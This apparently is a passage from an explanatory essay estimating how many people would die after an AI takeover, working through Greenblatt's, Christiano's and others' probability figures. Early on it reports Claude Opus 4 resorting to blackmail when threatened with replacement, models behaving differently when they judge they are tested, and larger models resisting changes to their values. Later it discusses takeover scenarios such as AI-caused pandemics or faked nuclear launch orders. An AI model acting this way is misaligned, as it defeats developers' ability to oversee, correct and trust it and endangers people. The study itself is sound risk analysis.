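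Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and this affects what they do. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. A related problem occurred in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, when the models treated real companies as part of an exercise.

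The hopeful view rests on how AI systems are made. Several participants in the later discussion of Christiano's argument pointed out that the dispute had been about minds in general, whereas the first very capable AIs will probably be developed from language models. These models learn from human writing, which contains roughly the human range of kindness, and further training makes them behave more kindly than most people. One commenter guessed that such an AI would by default be as kind as humans, within about a factor of ten, though training it to pursue other goals could reduce this. By Christiano's measure, even a thousandth of human kindness would be worth five years' delay.

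Christiano also answered the ice cream example by pointing to kindness, a human motive that survived as people gained more power, even though their taste for sugar led them to something new. People today have far more power over animals than their ancestors had, and some use it to save whales. Factory farming grew over the same period, so greater power has made human concern more visible but not dominant. Concern of that kind might still be enough for an AI to spare people if doing so took only a billionth of its resources.

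Some evidence doesn't depend on models behaving well in tests. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona inside a model before its answers showed any misalignment. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. That is a problem for developers who need to correct mistakes, but it would help a model's concern for people to last, if it had any. Both findings describe systems that think roughly in human concepts, so they can't rule out Habryka's worry that a superintelligence would replace those concepts with others in which "existing people" no longer mattered.

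The tests are also badly matched to the question in claim two. *ManagerBench* offered models gains of 10% or 50% for harming people, and in Lynch and colleagues' test an executive threatened to replace the model altogether. A model that gave people's welfare a billionth of the weight in its goals would fail all of these tests, yet that weight could be enough to keep people alive when sparing them takes almost nothing. A better experiment would test whether a model working on a long task protects someone when it has an incidental chance to do so at a trivial sacrifice and no prompt mentions the person's welfare. If models usually protected the person, that would support Christiano's argument more than any number of kind answers could. If they usually didn't, the worry that small priorities go unnoticed would look much more serious.

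## Combine the answers into an estimate

No experiment can show how often an AI would spare people after taking over, so anyone who wants a probability has to build it from guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that insiders trade personal estimates called p(doom). Most of these are single numbers with no calculation shown. Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research is more useful because it gives a number for each step, so readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate the total. He called the post low-effort notes on a speculative topic.

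### What the numbers count

Greenblatt estimates both the chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, and expected deaths, the average share of people now living who die. These can differ greatly. If there is an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does, expected deaths and the chance of extinction are both 50%. If exactly half of all people are certain to die, expected deaths are still 50%, but the chance of extinction is zero. Greenblatt imagined that most of the deaths would come within a few years, though extinction might take much longer.

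Both totals assume that a takeover has already happened. He counts uploads that people would not accept as deaths, and he also counts it as death if an AI turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent. He would not call it extinction if humanity knowingly chose to end.

### Deaths from industrial expansion

Greenblatt accepts claim one, and from there he reasons as follows:

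1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they care or because someone else would reward them.
2. A small motive fails about 20% of the time, for instance because the AIs are impatient or in a race. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 85% × 80% = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. There is a 30% chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. A large motive would probably overcome the obstacles in step 2, so he lowers the failure rate to 15%. The chance of a sufficient motive rises to 72%.
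4. That leaves 28%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%.
5. That 25% includes a 15% chance of extinction.

The multiplication is right, but the last two steps are judgement calls. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive at all, which fits his acceptance of claim one. The other 10 points would then mostly come from cases where the AIs care enough to save some people but not most of them.

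The 85% depends on assumptions about trade that may not hold. In the comments on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%. But the 75% assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. If there is only a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the 84% falls to 59%.

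The two reasons, kindness and trade, are also correlated, as Greenblatt agreed. If humans would not, on reflection, care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against AIs being kind and against anyone offering AIs a trade to save us. If AIs cared only in cases where trade would have saved people anyway, the combined chance would be 75% instead of 84%.

He had become somewhat more pessimistic by the time of these comments. He put the chance that expansion kills more than half of all people at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

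### Deaths during the takeover

Greenblatt guessed that if expansion doesn't wipe people out, the takeover kills 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thought it might kill most people or almost nobody, and expected weaker AIs to kill more. He also counted deaths from failed takeover attempts and later killings by AIs that want to secure their power.

Several readers thought Greenblatt's figure was much too low. One argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would find it simplest to kill nearly everyone with a disease once it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt had found some reassurance in human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. The reader replied that coup leaders generally need people to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't.

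Greenblatt replied that mass killing is risky because it may provoke a stronger response, and an AI whose power is growing steadily can wait. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the AIs kill people at the end, when doing so hardly affects their chances. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. His answer is good for an AI that can wait, but weaker for one that expects its developers to replace it soon or a rival to strike first.

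Another reader feared that an AI would trigger a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders, and rebuild afterwards with whatever robots were left. Greenblatt thought even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion deaths from the explosions themselves. The reader accepted that his information about nuclear winter was out of date.

### AIs that want people dead

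Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to, including a 4% chance of extinction. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might acquire a strange preference about them that is incompatible with their survival. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, and that harm could be worse than death.

He thinks such preferences are unlikely to last, because an AI that examined its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. But the same examination could also remove a kind preference about those humans. He could answer that respecting the wishes of whoever exists is a general principle, so it is more likely to last, which is plausible but hard to check.

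Christiano saw little reason for training to produce spite, since an AI gains nothing from it during training. A participant in the same discussion suggested that spite might still arise if developers train AIs to compete with one another, or try to teach them a sense of justice that turns out badly.

The preference need not be spiteful. One of Greenblatt's critics suggested that it could be a tiny wish to restore the Earth's ecosystems or to fill the planet with some other kind of intelligent life. Greenblatt replied that an AI could transform the Earth and still keep people alive using fairly few resources. That would satisfy many such wishes, though not a wish that people themselves be different.

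### Adding up the causes

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 29% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | About 7% |

The 29% consists of 15 points from extinction, 7 from cases where most people die, and 7 from cases where fewer do. Greenblatt gave no average for the last row. The 7% is based on the assumption that three-quarters of people die in the cases that stop short of extinction.

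If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%. Extinction is then 22% likely, which is consistent with Greenblatt's figure of about 25%, allowing for rounding. The average share of people who survive all three causes is 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93, or 50%, so expected deaths are also 50%, which matches his figure.

But the causes probably aren't independent, because the less an AI cares about people, the more likely it is to kill them for each of these reasons. If the three chances of extinction overlapped completely, the total would be only 15%.

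### Trying other people's numbers

Greenblatt's figures imply that about 70% of people die in expansion if the AIs' motive is too weak, and about 9% if it is strong enough. We can keep those averages and the last two rows of the table fixed and rerun the estimate for people who disagree with him about motives.

A sceptical reader of his post gave a 1% chance that an AI would pick up the right kind of concern in training, 1% that it would spare people because of a trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5–10% that it would spare them because of dealings with aliens, or roughly 10% in total. Another commenter, whose view was closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's, would accept at most 25% for kindness and thought even 10% too high for trade. If the two are independent, the combined chance is at most 33%. The commenter's own estimates were much lower, and a reasonable guess is 5% in total.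 Neither person expected an AI to have a large motive to spare people, so the table uses Greenblatt's original 20% failure rate for both.

| Whose inputs | Chance of a motive | Chance it isn't enough | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 85% | 15% | 22% | 51% |
| Second commenter, upper limits | 33% | 20% | 70% | 82% |
| Sceptical reader | 10% | 20% | 91% | 95% |
| Second commenter, own view | 5% | 20% | 95% | 97% |

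Soares would be near the bottom of this table. In 2023 he hesitated to be more than 90% sure that AIs would leave people dead, which allows roughly a 10% chance of enough concern, not counting any copies that aliens might buy. The result is about the same as with the sceptical reader's numbers. So someone can be fairly modest about this one step and still expect extinction, if they think trade won't save us.

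The next table starts from Greenblatt's inputs and changes one at a time.

| Change | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 51% |
| Chance of a motive falls from 85% to 10% | 91% | 94% |
| Motive fails 90% of the time, but some people survive | 22% | 79% |
| Motive fails 90% of the time, and nobody survives | 92% | 95% |
| Takeover is three times as deadly | 31% | 84% |
| AIs are five times as likely to want people dead | 35% | 66% |

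The chance that the AIs have a *strong enough* motive matters most. If a failed motive saves nobody, it makes little difference whether a pessimist lowers the chance of a motive or raises the chance that it fails. Much of the dispute over Greenblatt's 85% and 20% therefore depends on what "caring slightly" means. Someone will get a far too optimistic total if they count any preference as caring when setting the first number, but count only a willingness to give up a billionth of everything when setting the second.

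A reader who changes these numbers can also easily count a reason twice. Greenblatt's failure rate already includes races between AIs, so a reader who adds a separate chance of death from such races has to lower the failure rate first. His 85% already includes payments from aliens, so they can't be added as a separate reason for hope.

### Whether an upload has survived

These totals depend on what we count as death. Suppose a third of the AIs with a strong enough motive would upload everyone without asking. If we count that as death rather than survival, Greenblatt's inputs give a 44% chance of extinction instead of 22%, and expected deaths rise from 51% to 67%.

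Greenblatt thinks the definition makes little difference to his numbers. Keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources, and he expects that if an AI spares people, it will be mostly because it respects what they want. A rule against uploading people who regard it as death seems natural to him.

The second commenter thought this was too specific to hope for. An AI might decide that it knows better than we do what we would want after a month's thought. It could also offer people a choice between a bare shelter and a far more comfortable simulated life, and it's unclear whether accepting would be real consent. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but to see it as closer to death given their present beliefs.

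Other readers were less willing to count uploads as survivors. One pointed out that many religious people would rather die an ordinary death than have aliens keep a copy of them in a zoo. Another noted that the AI might store the copies and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that this would be death, but expected that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because it would take so few resources.

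Soares also thought these cases were too close to death to be worth mentioning when explaining the basic danger, though in 2023 he considered adding a footnote about them. He asked what we should say if an AI sold several copies of you, or if your copy first woke in an alien zoo billions of years from now. It is clearest to report uploads separately, so that readers can decide whether to count them as deaths.

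### Other estimates

Christiano's figure is close to Greenblatt's. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, so he thought about half of takeovers would kill most people. He saw a further 9% chance that most people die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war. He warned readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. One person who replied with his own estimates set aside a third of the probability for outcomes outside his categories.

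John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, drafted a response to Greenblatt in 2025 and published it in 2026. He gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He thought intermediate outcomes were unlikely because people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. Either they would win early, or the AI would destroy the armies, hospitals and power grids that keep people alive, and deaths would then rise very quickly. He compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

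Levin's argument is a good reason to doubt that half of humanity would die in a typical takeover. But Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and it could come from a mix of takeovers in which nearly everyone dies and takeovers in which nearly everyone survives. Levin's argument also applies less well to an AI that deliberately keeps a small population alive in shelters.

Levin calculated from his numbers that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. He seems to have assumed that a takeover happens in exactly the 37% of cases where more than 1% of people die. If everyone dies in the 29% and half of people die in the 8%, the average is 33/37, or 89%. But some takeovers might kill almost no one. If 10 of the other 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the average would be 33/47, or 70%.

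Surveys usually ask a broader question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people at a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction *or* permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, and a critic complained that most came from one circle of like-minded researchers. A wider group disagreed far more in an earlier forecasting tournament, where the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who had answered exactly zero.

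Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction *given* a takeover, while the survey's 25% is the chance that people die out or lose control for any reason. To turn Greenblatt's figure into an overall risk, we multiply it by the chance of a takeover. In a comment on the survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance that a takeover happens in that period and leads to extinction. People mistake Greenblatt's figure for the overall risk often enough that one reader asked him to add "conditional on AI takeover" to his conclusion, which he did.

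*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll from December 2025, shows how much an estimate of p(doom) can depend on the definition of "doom". About 80% of the 21 people who answered didn't count losing control as doom if people were otherwise well off. Twelve people estimated the chance that human-level AI would cause mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15%. One participant gave 15% for that outcome and a further 60% for a loss of control without mass death, so that person's p(doom) is 15% if doom means only mass death and 75% if it also includes loss of control.

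### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of 90%. In either case humanity loses control of its future, and he expects that future to be much worse. Soares agreed with him on this and wrote that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep people as something like zoo animals. For anyone who cares mainly about what humanity could become over millions of years, most of the loss comes from the takeover itself.

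Shulman objected in 2023 that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if death is not nearly certain, it would be misleading to tell people that it is, just as it would be for climate activists to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares doubted that people would still have those priorities after reflection. Even if Soares is right, people are entitled to decide for themselves, and they need an honest estimate to do so.

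Christiano thought losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of death. Another participant found this puzzling, and worried that readers would imagine survivors living in a small utopia. Someone who expected that might prefer the gamble to a long pause in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age.

Whether the expected death toll from a takeover affects a person's decision depends on how much risk they would accept. With Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover, each person's risk of death is 11% if a takeover is expected to kill 50% of people, and 21% if it is expected to kill 95%. Someone who would accept a 15% risk of death in exchange for the benefits of AI would go ahead at 11% and refuse at 21%. Someone with a limit of 1%, the median answer from the few people who addressed this in the December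 poll, would refuse at both.

The separate causes of death can matter even to someone who would refuse either way, because different measures would prevent them. Very slight concern for people could save them from industrial expansion, but Greenblatt thinks it would do little to stop an AI from killing them in order to win. Preventing early, failed takeover attempts could save many lives, even if AIs eventually took over.
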